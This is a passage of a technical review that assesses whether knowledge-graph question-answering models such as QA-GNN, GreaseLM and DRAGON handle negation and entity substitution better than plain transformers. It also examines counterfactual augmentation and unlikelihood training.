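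### The round brush and the dry book

To see how QA-GNN got all three versions of the brush question right, Yasunaga and colleagues examined the attention weights from the context node to the entities in the question:

| Condition in the question | QA-GNN's answer | Attention from the context node |
|---|---|---|
| not used for hair | art supply | Strong to "round brush", weak to "hair" |
| used for hair | hair brush | Strong to "hair" |
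| not used for art | hair brush | Weak to "art" |

For the original question, attention was diffuse in the first layer and moved away from "hair" only in later ones. Removing "not" led to strong attention on "hair". Replacing "hair" with "art" in the original question led to weak attention on "art", as it had been on "hair". According to QA-GNN's formula, a low weight from the context node to "hair" means that the "hair" node receives less information about the text.

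The first two versions of the question have the same linked nodes and edges, so the change in attention must have come from the text encoder, through the context node's vector or the relevance scores. The encoder therefore preserved the negation, and the effect on QA-GNN was strong enough to change its answer.

However, the example doesn't require much understanding of negation. Each option contains one of the two swapped words, "hair" or "art". A model could get all three versions right by choosing the option that shares this word with the question, or the other option if the question also contains "not". This rule would work better than ignoring "not", but it would fail whenever the "not" applied to something else.

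The question about the very dry book is a harder test:

| Version | Correct answer | QA-GNN's answer |
|---|---|---|
| very dry, may become | bored | bored (right) |
| very dry, may not become | interested | interested (right) |
| not dry, may become | interested | interested (right) |
| not dry, may not become | bored | interested (wrong) |

QA-GNN got one more version right than RoBERTa, but its consistency on this set would still be zero. A model that chose "interested" whenever the question contained at least one "not" would give the same answers, so they don't show that QA-GNN identified what either "not" applied to.

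Yasunaga and colleagues leave double negation to future work and don't explain the failure. One possible cause is that the context node's single vector has to represent both negations and what each applies to. Another is that the training questions contain too few double negations to learn from. Telling these causes apart would require training the same model on more double negations, then testing it on new ones.

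### What later designs change

Before the first layer of message passing, QA-GNN gives the graph one summary of the text and a relevance score for each node. Four later models change how or when the text and graph exchange information, but they use much the same retrieval method and, for everyday questions, also start from RoBERTa.

#### JointLK: every word to every node

Sun and colleagues argue that a single context node is too coarse. JointLK keeps a separate vector for each token of the text and compares every token with every node:

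Sᵢⱼ = w · [qᵢ; xⱼ; qᵢ ∘ xⱼ]

Here qᵢ is the vector of token *i*, xⱼ is the vector of node *j*, ∘ multiplies them entry by entry, and *w* is a vector of learned weights. The semicolons join the three parts into one vector. A high Sᵢⱼ means the token and the node are relevant to each other. The model uses these scores to update each node with information from the tokens and each token with information from the nodes, so the token "not" can directly affect the node "hair".

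JointLK repeats this exchange in five layers, and each layer removes the nodes that receive the least attention from the text. In the best setting, each layer keeps 92% of its nodes, which leaves about 66% (0.92⁵) at the end. In the guitar example, this removed "wood" and "burn", the nodes related to "singe".

Pruning could also do harm. If the model processes a negation incorrectly in an early layer and removes the node for the right answer, later layers can't restore it.

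#### GreaseLM: repeated exchange

GreaseLM keeps the exchange narrow but repeats it. Its text side has 24 layers, as in RoBERTa-large. The first 19 process only text, and each of the last five works alongside a layer of the graph network. Zhang and colleagues add a special token to the text and a special node to the graph, and mix their vectors after each of these five layers:

[h_int; e_int] = MInt([h̃_int; ẽ_int])

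The vectors h̃_int and ẽ_int represent the special token and node before mixing, h_int and e_int represent them after mixing, and MInt is a two-layer network. In the next layer, the token passes information to the other words, and the node passes information to the linked entities. Unlike in QA-GNN, facts from the graph can therefore change how the model encodes the words, and those new encodings can then influence the graph again.

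Zhang and colleagues give an example question about bugs and windshields that contains the word "unlikely". GreaseLM correctly answered "airplane", and QA-GNN answered "motor vehicle". In GreaseLM, attention to the "bug" node rose in the middle layers and fell by the last, while in QA-GNN it kept rising over several layers. This is consistent with GreaseLM using the later exchanges to take "unlikely" into account, but it is only one example.

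#### DRGN: updated relevance

Zheng and Kordjamshidi (2022), in *Dynamic Relevance Graph Network for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, replace QA-GNN's fixed relevance scores with ones that the model recalculates in every layer. If the columns of a matrix *H* are the current vectors of all the nodes, including one for the question, the relevance matrix is

M = HᵀH

Each entry of *M* is the dot product of two nodes' vectors, so nodes with similar vectors have high relevance to each other. DRGN uses *M* to scale messages along existing edges and to pass information between nodes that ConceptNet doesn't connect. In one example, this linked "guitar" with "playing instrument" and led to the correct answer, "music room".

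For negation, this means the question can affect every node directly, and its relevance to a node can fall as processing continues. But the "not" still enters the graph through a single text vector, as in QA-GNN. Zheng and Kordjamshidi compare a question about playing baseball with a negated version. MHGRN, a 2020 model without a context node, followed the same chain of facts for both, ending at "fun to play". QA-GNN and DRGN switched to a suitable chain for the negated version, and DRGN's was shorter.

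#### DRAGON: joint pretraining

Yasunaga, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Bidirectional Language-Knowledge Graph Pretraining*, keep the design of GreaseLM but change the training. Their model, DRAGON, is trained to combine text and graph before it is trained on any question-answering data. They paired passages from a 6 GB collection of books with subgraphs of ConceptNet, hid 15% of the tokens and 15% of the edges, and trained the model to fill in both.

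To predict a hidden edge, DRAGON gives each possible fact a score:

score(h, r, t) = h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + hₙrₙtₙ

The vectors *h* and *t* represent the two entities, and *r* represents the relation between them. Training raises the scores of the hidden edges and lowers those of random false ones. A path from "round brush" to "art supply" in the graph can help the model fill in "art supplies" in the text, and a text that mentions using a round brush for hair can help it restore the edge between "round brush" and "hair".

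Neither filling in hidden words nor predicting hidden edges specifically teaches DRAGON what "not" does. BERT didn't learn to handle negation reliably from filling in words, and predicting edges might even train DRAGON to ignore it. If a passage says that a brush is *not* for hair, and the hidden edge is the one between "round brush" and "hair" in ConceptNet, the correct prediction is still that the edge exists. Such cases may be rare, but they reward the model for treating a denial as an assertion. Any improvement on negation would have to come from more general practice in combining text and graph.

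DRAGON responded to negation in the team's examples. One question asks where somebody would use a chair "and store one", and DRAGON's last layer attended strongly to "school" and weakly to "trip". When the team changed the ending to "but not store one", the layer attended strongly to "trip" and "beach", and DRAGON changed its answer accordingly. RoBERTa and GreaseLM had trouble with these questions. However, the edit also replaced "and" with "but", so DRAGON may have been responding partly to that change.

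## Do knowledge-graph models handle negation and entity changes better?

Models that read a knowledge graph answer more negated questions correctly than the plain transformers they are built on. Most of them improve by about the same margin on every other kind of question, so the gain is weak evidence that they handle negation itself better. Only DRAGON seems to have narrowed the gap between negated questions and the rest. There is hardly any evidence on entity changes beyond worked examples.

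### Negated test questions

Yasunaga and colleagues picked out the CommonsenseQA test questions that contain words such as "no", "not", "nothing" and "unlikely". They compared plain RoBERTa with several models that add a graph to it. Zheng and Kordjamshidi later reported a score for DRGN on questions chosen in the same way. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on all test questions and on the negated ones:

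| Model | All test questions | Negated questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no graph | 68.7% | 54.2% | 14.5 |
| KagNet | 69.0% | 54.2% | 14.8 |
| MHGRN | 71.1% | 54.8% | 16.3 |
| QA-GNN without edges between text and graph | 71.5% | 55.1% | 16.4 |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 58.8% | 14.6 |
| DRGN | 74.0% or 75.0% | 60.1% | 13.9 or 14.9 |

QA-GNN beat RoBERTa by 4.6 points on the negated questions, while the older graph models, KagNet and MHGRN, hardly improved on RoBERTa. Most of the gain disappeared when Yasunaga and colleagues removed the edges between QA-GNN's context node and the graph. They conclude that passing messages between the text and the graph helps with negation. Their pilot study on logical queries also supports this, although only some of those queries contained a negation.

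But QA-GNN also gained 4.7 points on all questions, so its accuracy on negated questions remained about 14.5 points below its overall accuracy. It made 15% fewer errors than RoBERTa overall but only 10% fewer on negated questions. These figures show that QA-GNN is more accurate than RoBERTa, but not that it is better at handling negation in particular.

The version without the edges gained 2.8 points on all questions but only 0.9 on negated ones, and MHGRN shows the same pattern. A graph that the text can't influence may help mainly when there is no negation, since a close connection between a question and an option counts in the option's favour even if a "not" rules it out. Adding the edges raised the gain on negated questions to match the gain on the others. If that holds on a larger test, the edges fix a problem that earlier graph models had, but RoBERTa's original problem remains.

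The gap between DRGN's overall accuracy and its accuracy on negated questions is uncertain because Zheng and Kordjamshidi give its overall test accuracy as 75.0% beside the negation result and 74.0% in their main comparison. They say that without its question node, DRGN falls back to about MHGRN's level on negated questions, but the table they cite for this gives only accuracy across all development questions.

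### GreaseLM and JointLK on development questions

The GreaseLM and JointLK papers each use a subset of negated questions from the same 1,221 development questions. GreaseLM's subset has 83 questions and JointLK's has 133.

| Slice | Model | All development questions | Negated questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83 questions | RoBERTa, no graph | 73.1% | 63.8% | 9.3 |
| 83 questions | QA-GNN | 76.5% | 66.2% | 10.3 |
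| 83 questions | GreaseLM | 78.5% | 69.9% | 8.6 |
| 133 questions | QA-GNN | 77.0% | 72.2% | 4.8 |
| 133 questions | JointLK | 78.4% | 75.2% | 3.2 |

GreaseLM's gap is 0.7 points smaller than RoBERTa's, a difference of less than one answer on 83 questions. JointLK's gap is 1.6 points smaller than QA-GNN's, or about two answers. Sun and colleagues didn't include plain RoBERTa, so their comparison shows at most that one graph model is better than another.

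### What a keyword slice measures

QA-GNN's score on "questions with negation" depends heavily on who chose the questions. It is 58.8% on the test slice, 66.2% on GreaseLM's 83 questions and 72.2% on JointLK's 133, though the last two slices come from the same development set. This 13-point range is larger than the differences between models that the slices are meant to measure.

The keyword lists account for some of this. Sun and colleagues' examples include "never", "don't", "didn't" and "couldn't" as well as the words Yasunaga and colleagues mention. Both teams count "unlikely" as a negation, while GreaseLM's developers treat it as a hedge, a word that expresses uncertainty. If the 83 questions were all among the 133 and both teams tested equally good copies of QA-GNN, the model would have got about 55 of the 83 right and about 41 (82%) of the other 50. Those 50 questions would be easier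 than the average question in the dataset, so a cue such as "didn't" may often make no difference to the answer.

A keyword slice can also miss negations. The published examples of keywords don't include "without", so the CommonsenseQA question about watching water fall without getting wet might not count as negated. Negative prefixes are even harder to find with a list of whole words.

Better keywords would not fix a more basic problem, which is that the questions are not minimal pairs: nobody asked the models the same questions with the "not" removed. A model may do badly on the slice because it ignores "not", because it lacks the relevant fact, or because people tend to write longer and more awkward questions when they use a negation. Similarly, a graph may raise the score by supplying a missing fact. The slice measures how many negated questions a model gets right, which matters to users,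 but it can't show whether the model changed its answer because of the negation.

### How many answers the differences rest on

The slices are so small that the leads amount to only a few questions. On one slice of 133 negated questions, JointLK answered 100 correctly and QA-GNN answered 96. On the other slice, the scores correspond to 58 correct answers out of 83 for GreaseLM, 55 for QA-GNN and 53 for RoBERTa.

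The exact sign test needs the number of questions on which only one of the two models was right. The teams don't report it, but we can calculate the best case for the newer model. If it answered everything correctly that the older model did, plus a few more, every disagreement would be in its favour:

| Comparison | Lead | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GreaseLM over QA-GNN | 3 of 83 | 2/2³ = 0.25 |
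| JointLK over QA-GNN | 4 of 133 | 2/2⁴ = 0.125 |
| GreaseLM over RoBERTa | 5 of 83 | 2/2⁵ = 0.0625 |

Even in the best case, none of the three leads is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which would require a lead of at least six questions.

The true p-values are probably much higher. In *GNN Is a Counter?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained their own graph model more than once. Each of two copies answered about 74.5% of the CommonsenseQA test questions correctly, but both were right on only 69%, so exactly one was right on roughly 11%. If JointLK and QA-GNN differ that much, exactly one of them is right on about 15 of the 133 questions. A 10 to 6 split, which also gives a lead of four, has a p-value of 0.45.

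QA-GNN's 4.6-point gain on the test questions with negation also rests on few questions. The in-house test set has 1,241 questions. If negation is about as common there as in the two development slices, between 84 and 135 of them contain one. The gain is then about four to six questions, and DRGN's 1.3-point lead over QA-GNN is one or two. Accuracy also varies between retrained copies of the same model. QA-GNN's standard deviation on the whole test set was about 0.9 points, and we would expect roughly three times that on a slice a tenth of the size. Averaging over several copies reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.

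Using development questions probably also overstates the newer models' lead, because developers tune their models on these questions and usually spend more effort on their own model than on the one they want to beat. The overall scores fit this explanation, as the leads over QA-GNN are smaller on the test questions than on the development questions. GreaseLM's lead falls from 2.0 points to 0.8, JointLK's from 1.3 to 1.0, and DRGN's from 1.7 to 0.6. The leads on negated questions might also be smaller on a test set.

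### DRAGON's larger gain

DRAGON did much better when its developers tested it on the questions containing a negation from the combined development sets of CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, a set of four-option questions about elementary science. It got 75.2% of them right, compared with 65.1% for both QA-GNN and GreaseLM and 61.7% for RoBERTa.

The 13.5-point lead is unlikely to be noise. If the slice has around 150 questions, the lead amounts to about 20 more correct answers. For that difference not to be statistically significant at the 5% level, the two models would have to disagree on about 100 of the 150 questions, which is hard to imagine when one is built from the other.

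Other groups of questions from the same development sets show how much of the gain is particular to negation:

| Questions with | RoBERTa | DRAGON | Gain in points | Share of RoBERTa's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a negation | 61.7% | 75.2% | 13.5 | 35% |
| a conjunction ("and", "but") | 70.9% | 79.6% | 8.7 | 30% |
| a hedge ("sometimes", "maybe") | 68.6% | 77.5% | 8.9 | 28% |
| no prepositional phrase | 67.6% | 79.1% | 11.5 | 35% |
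| one prepositional phrase | 71.0% | 78.2% | 7.2 | 25% |
| two prepositional phrases | 71.1% | 77.8% | 6.7 | 23% |
| three prepositional phrases | 73.1% | 80.9% | 7.8 | 29% |
| more than ten entities | 74.5% | 83.5% | 9.0 | 35% |

DRAGON's largest gain over RoBERTa, in percentage points, was on negated questions. RoBERTa scored 6 to 11 points lower on them than on the four groups sorted by prepositional phrases, which together cover most of the questions. DRAGON scored 3 to 6 points lower, so the gap fell by about half. However, DRAGON removed about the same share of errors on negated questions as on two groups unrelated to negation. It may have improved most on negated questions because RoBERTa had the most room to improve there.

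DRAGON's pretraining used a large collection of books, and its developers say they trained the RoBERTa baseline further on the same text for the same number of steps. This is a sensible control for the extra text, but the baseline scores 68.7% on the CommonsenseQA test questions, exactly the score Yasunaga and colleagues had reported for RoBERTa without the extra training. Either the books made no difference to the score or the figure comes from the earlier paper.

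Other versions of DRAGON suggest that training on text alone added little. With the same network, training only to predict hidden words gave 74.3% on CommonsenseQA and 67.2% on OpenBookQA, close to GreaseLM's 74.2% and 66.9%. Training to predict both hidden words and hidden edges gave 76.0% and 72.0%. A version with the graph turned into sentences still reached 74.7% and 70.1%. Most of DRAGON's advantage over RoBERTa may therefore come from having the facts, and a smaller part from their arrangement as a graph. These are overall scores, though, and the versions might rank differently on negated questions.

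DRAGON's result is the best evidence that a graph can help with negation. It also suggests that predicting hidden edges doesn't do serious harm, even though it can reward the model for treating a denial as an assertion. But DRAGON still hasn't been tested on minimal pairs. Its developers changed a few questions by hand, and the model adjusted its answers. For example, when they added that somebody doesn't enjoy pre-recorded performances, DRAGON switched to "concert hall". A few chosen examples aren't enough to estimate how often it would do this.

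### A graph component that only counts edges

If graph models owed their gains to careful reasoning over facts, a much cruder use of the graph should do worse. Wang and colleagues tested this with Graph Soft Counter, which replaces QA-GNN's graph neural network with little more than addition:

1. A small network gives every edge a value between 0 and 1. Its only inputs are the relation, such as "desires", and whether each end of the edge is a concept from the question, a concept from the option or the context node.
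2. Each node adds up the values of the edges that lead to it.
3. The program passes these sums along the edges and adds them up once more.
4. The total at the context node is the option's graph score. The model adds it to the score that RoBERTa gives the option from the text.

Graph Soft Counter's graph component does not receive the wording of the question or the names of the concepts. An "is" edge from an option to a question concept has a value of 0.31 whatever the two concepts are. The component has about 3,000 trainable parameters, while QA-GNN's has 2.8 million. Even so, Graph Soft Counter scored higher than QA-GNN on the CommonsenseQA test questions (74.48% compared with 73.41%) and on OpenBookQA (70.33% compared with 67.80%).

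An even simpler version counts how often each kind of edge occurs and feeds the counts to a small network. It reached 74.13% on CommonsenseQA. The counting models clearly do at least about as well as the more elaborate network, but the differences of about one point are too small to establish that counting is better.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the existing models to see which ones mattered. Removing the relevance scores and nearly all the information in the nodes' starting vectors did not lower QA-GNN's accuracy. This matters for negation because the relevance scores are one of only two ways for "not" to influence QA-GNN's graph. Yasunaga and colleagues, however, found that removing the scores lowered development accuracy from 76.5% to 75.6%, so the scores may help slightly.

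If "not" has no node of its own, adding it to a question doesn't change a counter's graph score for any option, so only RoBERTa's part of the total can change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RoBERTa handles "not used for hair" correctly and scores "art supply" 2.6 and "hair brush" 2.2. If the graph adds 0.5 to "art supply" and 1.0 to "hair brush", the totals are 3.1 and 3.2, and the model wrongly chooses "hair brush" because of the graph.

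Negative facts don't help either. Every edge has a positive value, so no edge can count against an option. The relation "does not desire" has one of the 30 highest values, 0.70, for edges between two question concepts, but those edges are the same for all five options and should largely cancel out. For edges between a question concept and an option, it isn't in the top 30, so its value must be below 0.04. A "desires" edge from an option to a question concept gets 0.22. The counter has therefore learned to treat "does not desire" as weak evidence for an option, and it can't give the same edge more weight when the question asks what somebody does *not* want.

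We expect Graph Soft Counter to gain less on negated questions than on others, as MHGRN did, but Wang and colleagues don't report a score for negated questions. If it matched QA-GNN's 58.8%, messages between text and graph could hardly explain QA-GNN's gain. A clearly lower score would be good evidence for Yasunaga and colleagues' explanation. The overall results already show that a model can benefit from ConceptNet without anything resembling reasoning about the question's content.

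### Corrupting the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, asked whether the facts in the graph need to be right. They trained two models, MHGRN and RN, on the original ConceptNet, then altered every edge and tested the models again without retraining. Both models combine paths through the graph. They used a small version of BERT to read the text, so they score lower than the RoBERTa models.

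| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph (separate text-only model) | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped between random edges | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Relations replaced by implausible ones | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Edges redirected to the wrong entities | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
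| All but ten edges deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Summary of the graph replaced by zeros | 53.1% | 54.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

On OpenBookQA, the models kept nearly all of their gain over the text-only model when almost no edges were left in the graph. They kept more than half of it when the graph's summary was replaced with zeros, which left them answering from text alone. Accurate facts at test time therefore can't explain most of the improvement. Training with a graph may have improved the text encoder, or the text-only model may have come out of training unusually weak.

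On CommonsenseQA, the simple corruptions eliminated the whole gain, while the trained program preserved just over half of it. The program had learned by trial and error to choose relations that made little sense but kept the model's accuracy high. Its success shows that wrong facts can sometimes work almost as well as right ones. But the effect of the simple corruptions shows that these models do depend on the relations in ConceptNet, at least for questions that people wrote from it.

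One of Raman and colleagues' examples happens to involve a negation. James chose not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal, and the question asks what type he chose instead. In the original graph, MHGRN gave the most weight for the answer to a path from "print" to "handwritten" along an edge labelled Antonym, which is a good reason to choose "handwritten". In the corrupted graph, the corresponding path was labelled NotDesires, which makes no sense.

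People also found the original paths unhelpful. For 30 questions per dataset, they rated whether the path that MHGRN weighted most heavily for each answer option was relevant to the question and that option. The ratings averaged 0.08 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though MHGRN had answered all these questions correctly. QA-GNN is a later design, and its attention weights may be more informative. Still, the low ratings are a reason for caution about the brush example, where Yasunaga and colleagues take a shift of attention away from "hair" as a sign that the model handles negation in a structured way.

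### Changes of entity

Yasunaga and colleagues mention entity changes among QA-GNN's strengths, but they give only one example, the brush question with "hair" changed to "art". They report no score over a set of edited questions.

The QA-GNN and JointLK papers report accuracy by the number of entities in a question. QA-GNN scored 73.5% on test questions with more than ten entities and 73.4% on those with ten or fewer, and JointLK did particularly well on questions with more than seven. These comparisons test whether a model can handle a larger subgraph, but they don't involve replacing one entity with another.

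An experiment with entity swaps finally appeared in August 2026, when Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Query-Side Attacks on GNN-Based KGQA*, edited questions for GNN-RAG, a system that looks up facts in Freebase. An entity linker identifies the main entity in the question, and a search collects facts around it. A graph neural network then ranks candidate answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model writes the reply. The system has no answer options to choose from, so it fails if the search starts from the wrong entity.

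For the entity test, a larger Llama model replaced the main entity in each question with another from the same domain, which gave the question a new answer. The researchers used two datasets, ComplexWebQuestions, where an answer takes two to four steps through the graph, and WebQSP, where it takes one or two:

| | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| Linker finds a correct entity, original questions | 57.4% | 68.3% |
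| Linker finds a correct entity, swapped questions | 23.1% | 14.1% |
| System answers correctly, original questions | 52.9% | 74.3% |
| System answers correctly, swapped questions | 0.31% | 0.06% |
| Swapped questions, correct entity supplied | 8.2% | 44.6% |

After the swap, the system answered about 11 of 3,531 questions correctly on the first dataset and one of 1,639 on the second. Kumar and Mishra attribute this mainly to the linker, the program that reads the question and picks the matching node in the graph. A graph has separate nodes for Spain and Portugal, but these don't help if the linker picks the wrong one. Supplying the correct entity helped a lot on WebQSP, which supports their explanation.

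However, the figures exaggerate the weakness. For 45.6% of the swapped questions in ComplexWebQuestions, Freebase contains no path to an answer, so no system could have found one in it. On the rest, accuracy was only 0.31%, rising to 14.1% when the correct entity was supplied. The researchers checked samples of their other edits by hand but not of the entity swaps, so some answer keys may be wrong. That could help explain why accuracy was close to zero even though the linker found a correct entity for 23.1% of the questions. For WebQSP, the researchers contradict themselves by saying that every swapped question can be answered but giving a different score, 51.4%, for the answerable ones.

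The original and swapped scores also seem to come from different set-ups. Kumar and Mishra attribute a large drop on another edit to the difference between taking entities from an answer key and finding them with the linker. If the original scores relied on the answer key, the swap didn't cause all of the fall. Supplying the correct entity also involved changing the search method, so the recovery doesn't measure the linker's effect alone.

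The study's main edits changed neither the entities nor the answer. Reordering the steps in a question or adding a harmless condition reduced accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions from 52.9% to 0.68%. When the researchers gave the system the edited question with the facts retrieved for the original, accuracy was 52.8%. They attribute the drop to the search rather than to the graph neural network. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that 89% of the retrieved facts overlapped between the original and edited questions. Another graph system, EPR-KGQA, answered 59.2% of the reordered questions correctly, so not all such systems share the weakness.

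None of the edits was a negation. The entity results also cover only a graph system, so we can't tell from them whether a plain transformer would have done better on the same questions. They do show that a tester should record which node the system selected, because otherwise an entity that the linker never found looks the same as a fact that the network failed to use.

### Large models with a knowledge graph

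No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a large language model with and without a knowledge graph on negated questions. All the negation results for graph models come from fine-tuned, RoBERTa-based systems built between 2019 and 2022.

Those results may not carry over to large language models. A large model has already learned many of the everyday facts in ConceptNet, so a graph has less to add. QA-GNN compresses the whole question into one vector, whereas a large model usually receives facts from a graph as sentences in its prompt, where every word can interact with every fact. That could make it easier to apply a "not" to the right fact. But models also tend to repeat words that have just appeared. If the question is "What is not the capital of Spain?" and the program retrieves "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the prompt contains the answer that the model should avoid.

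### The experiment that is missing

To find out whether a graph helps with negation and entity changes, researchers would need to train the same text model with and without a graph on the same questions, then score both versions for consistency on minimal pairs. The published comparisons do the hard part, which is keeping the text model fixed, but they don't include minimal pairs.

The test should contain several kinds of pair and report them separately:

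- a negation that changes the answer, with "not" added to half of the originals and removed from the other half
- a negation that leaves the answer alone because its scope lies elsewhere
- a new entity that changes the answer and has its own node in the graph
- two entities that change places, so that the linked nodes stay the same
- a rewording that changes neither the meaning nor the answer

If the graph helps because a new entity brings new facts, the gain should be largest where the new entity has its own node and small where two entities are swapped. A general improvement would be about equal in all five groups.

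A few extra versions of the model would help explain any gain:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Plain RoBERTa and QA-GNN | Whether adding the graph makes answers more consistent |
| QA-GNN with and without edges between text and graph | Whether the graph component needs information from the question |
| QA-GNN and Graph Soft Counter | Whether its network does anything useful beyond counting edges |
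| QA-GNN trained on the real graph and on a scrambled one | Whether the facts matter, or only the extra network |

The model has to be trained with the scrambled graph from the start. Raman and colleagues corrupted their graphs after training, so they tested their models on a kind of graph that was absent from the training data. This may have lowered the scores for a reason unrelated to the facts in the graph.

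The test wouldn't have to be huge. If only the graph version were consistent on 10% of the pairs and only the plain version on 5%, about 470 pairs of one kind would give an 80% chance of a significant result. At the one to three minutes per edit that Gardner and colleagues reported, one person could write them in a few days, though checking the answers would take longer. Training several copies of each version would show whether the difference persists after retraining.

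The same pairs could be used to test a current large model. Testers would ask it each question three times, in separate chats: alone, with facts retrieved from the graph, and with the same number of unrelated facts. The unrelated facts control for prompt length, which can change a model's answers by itself. Testers should also run the model with and without reasoning, since reasoning has reduced negation errors in several studies and might leave little for the graph to improve.

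## Training plain transformers on edited examples

A plain transformer can learn to respond to negation without a graph if its training examples require it to. After Tan and Blanco fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SNLI, the collection of ordinary sentence pairs, it got only 6% right on questions such as whether a man who does not own a dog must also not own a mammal (no, because he might own a cat). Guessing would get 50%. The same model got 64.4% on the related ScoNe test. When trained on ScoNe's own examples instead, it scored between 97.5% and 100% on each of the test's six types of sentence. She et al. describe a similar result for BERT, which failed two negation tests after training on standard data and passed them after further training on examples like those in the tests.

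So the network can learn the pattern. But ScoNe's training and test questions come from the same six sentence types, so a near-perfect score doesn't show that the model would handle a different negation in a different kind of question.

### Editing training examples so that the answer changes

Counterfactually augmented data is training data that includes copies of examples edited to change the correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had crowdworkers reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. They also had workers edit either the first or the second sentence in SNLI's sentence pairs.

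The edits are meant to remove misleading clues. In the original data, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. Workers usually left such words unchanged, so in the combined data these words appear about equally often with both labels and no longer help the model guess the label.

BERT's accuracy on the sentence pairs, which have three possible labels, was as follows:

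| Training data | Training pairs | Original pairs | First sentence edited | Second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 1,670 | 72.2% | 39.7% | 59.5% |
| Originals only | 8,300 | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| Originals and edits | 8,300 | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Originals only | 500,000 | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

With the same number of training pairs, including edited examples raised accuracy by 20 points on pairs whose first sentence had been edited and lowered it by about four points on the original pairs. Even training on 500,000 ordinary pairs was less effective than including edits when the first sentence had been edited, although it was more effective for everything else.

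The film reviews provided some evidence that the benefit extends beyond edited text. BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and edited reviews was 4 to 5 points more accurate on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews, and tweets than BERT trained on 3,400 originals. However, Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could learn to tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Some of the improvement on edited reviews could therefore come from recognizing the editors' style.

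### Learning one edit does not teach another

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) later reported less encouraging results in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. RoBERTa trained on the same 8,300 sentence pairs did no better than RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs when tested on MNLI, which has the same task but more varied texts. One likely reason is that an edited copy repeats most of the original's wording, so the edited set had only about 70% as many different short phrases as the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues add that Khashabi's team had found much the same for BoolQ's yes/no questions.

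The edits made one negation problem worse. In a test that adds the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, the model trained with edits did worse than one trained on only the 1,700 originals. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a probable cause. In SNLI, a second sentence containing "not" usually contradicts the first, and the crowdworkers' edits had strengthened this pattern. On MNLI pairs where the second sentence was negated but did not contradict the first, training with edits lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7%.

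Joshi and He also explain why training on one kind of edit can weaken the response to another. If every edit in the training data adds or removes "not", as in "used for hair" and "not used for hair", the word "hair" appears equally often with "hair brush" and "art supply" as the answer. "Hair" is then as uninformative to the model as "horror" was in the film reviews, although replacing it with "art" should change the answer.

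They tested this by training RoBERTa on 9,427 BoolQ questions, replacing 683 of them with edited ones of a single type:

| Edits in the training data | Tested on negation | Tested on replaced words | Tested on replaced phrases | Tested on changed quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 65.8% | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| Negation | 72.9% | 63.2% | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Replaced words | 64.3% | 77.4% | 80.8% | 70.8% |

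Training on negation edits raised accuracy on negation by 10 points but brought little or no improvement on the other three kinds of edit. The small drops are within the variation between retrained copies of the model. Of these edits, replacing single words is the closest to entity substitution, and training on it helped with most changes of wording but hardly with negation. A model that has to handle both negation and entity substitution therefore probably needs training examples of both.

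Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of SNLI training pairs at 1,400. Edits need not be minimal to help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some settings training on these rewrites worked better than training on the human edits.

### Penalizing the original answer

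Instead of supplying a new answer, training can lower the probability of the old one. Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding by Understanding Not*, used a program to negate sentences from Wikipedia and hide one word. They put the positive sentence first, because otherwise the model couldn't know which word the negation ruled out:

*Humans have a rational soul. Humans do not have a rational ___.*

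The word to avoid, xᵤ, is "soul". If x₁:T is the whole text, with that word hidden, the unlikelihood penalty is

L = −log(1 − p(xᵤ | x₁:T))

If BERT gives "soul" a probability of 90%, the penalty is −log(0.1), or about 2.3. At 10%, the penalty is about 0.1. In other training examples, the second sentence copies the first exactly, and a separate penalty discourages BERT from changing its original predictions. Training on these examples keeps BERT from learning to avoid every word it has just read.

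The researchers then tested BERT on single statements such as "iOS is not developed by ___". The table gives the share that it completed with the answer to the positive version:

| Source of the facts | Original BERT | Trained only to keep its predictions | Trained with unlikelihood as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| ConceptNet | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| T-REx (from Wikidata) | 21.4% | 21.8% | 11.9% |
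| Google-RE (births and deaths) | 3.8% | 4.0% | 1.1% |

On average, errors fell from 9% to 4%, and accuracy on positive statements changed by less than half a point. More than half of the improvement on SQuAD and ConceptNet came without the unlikelihood penalty (middle column). On the other two sources, all of the improvement came from the penalty. The test statements had no positive sentence before them, so BERT had learned more than to avoid repeating a nearby word.

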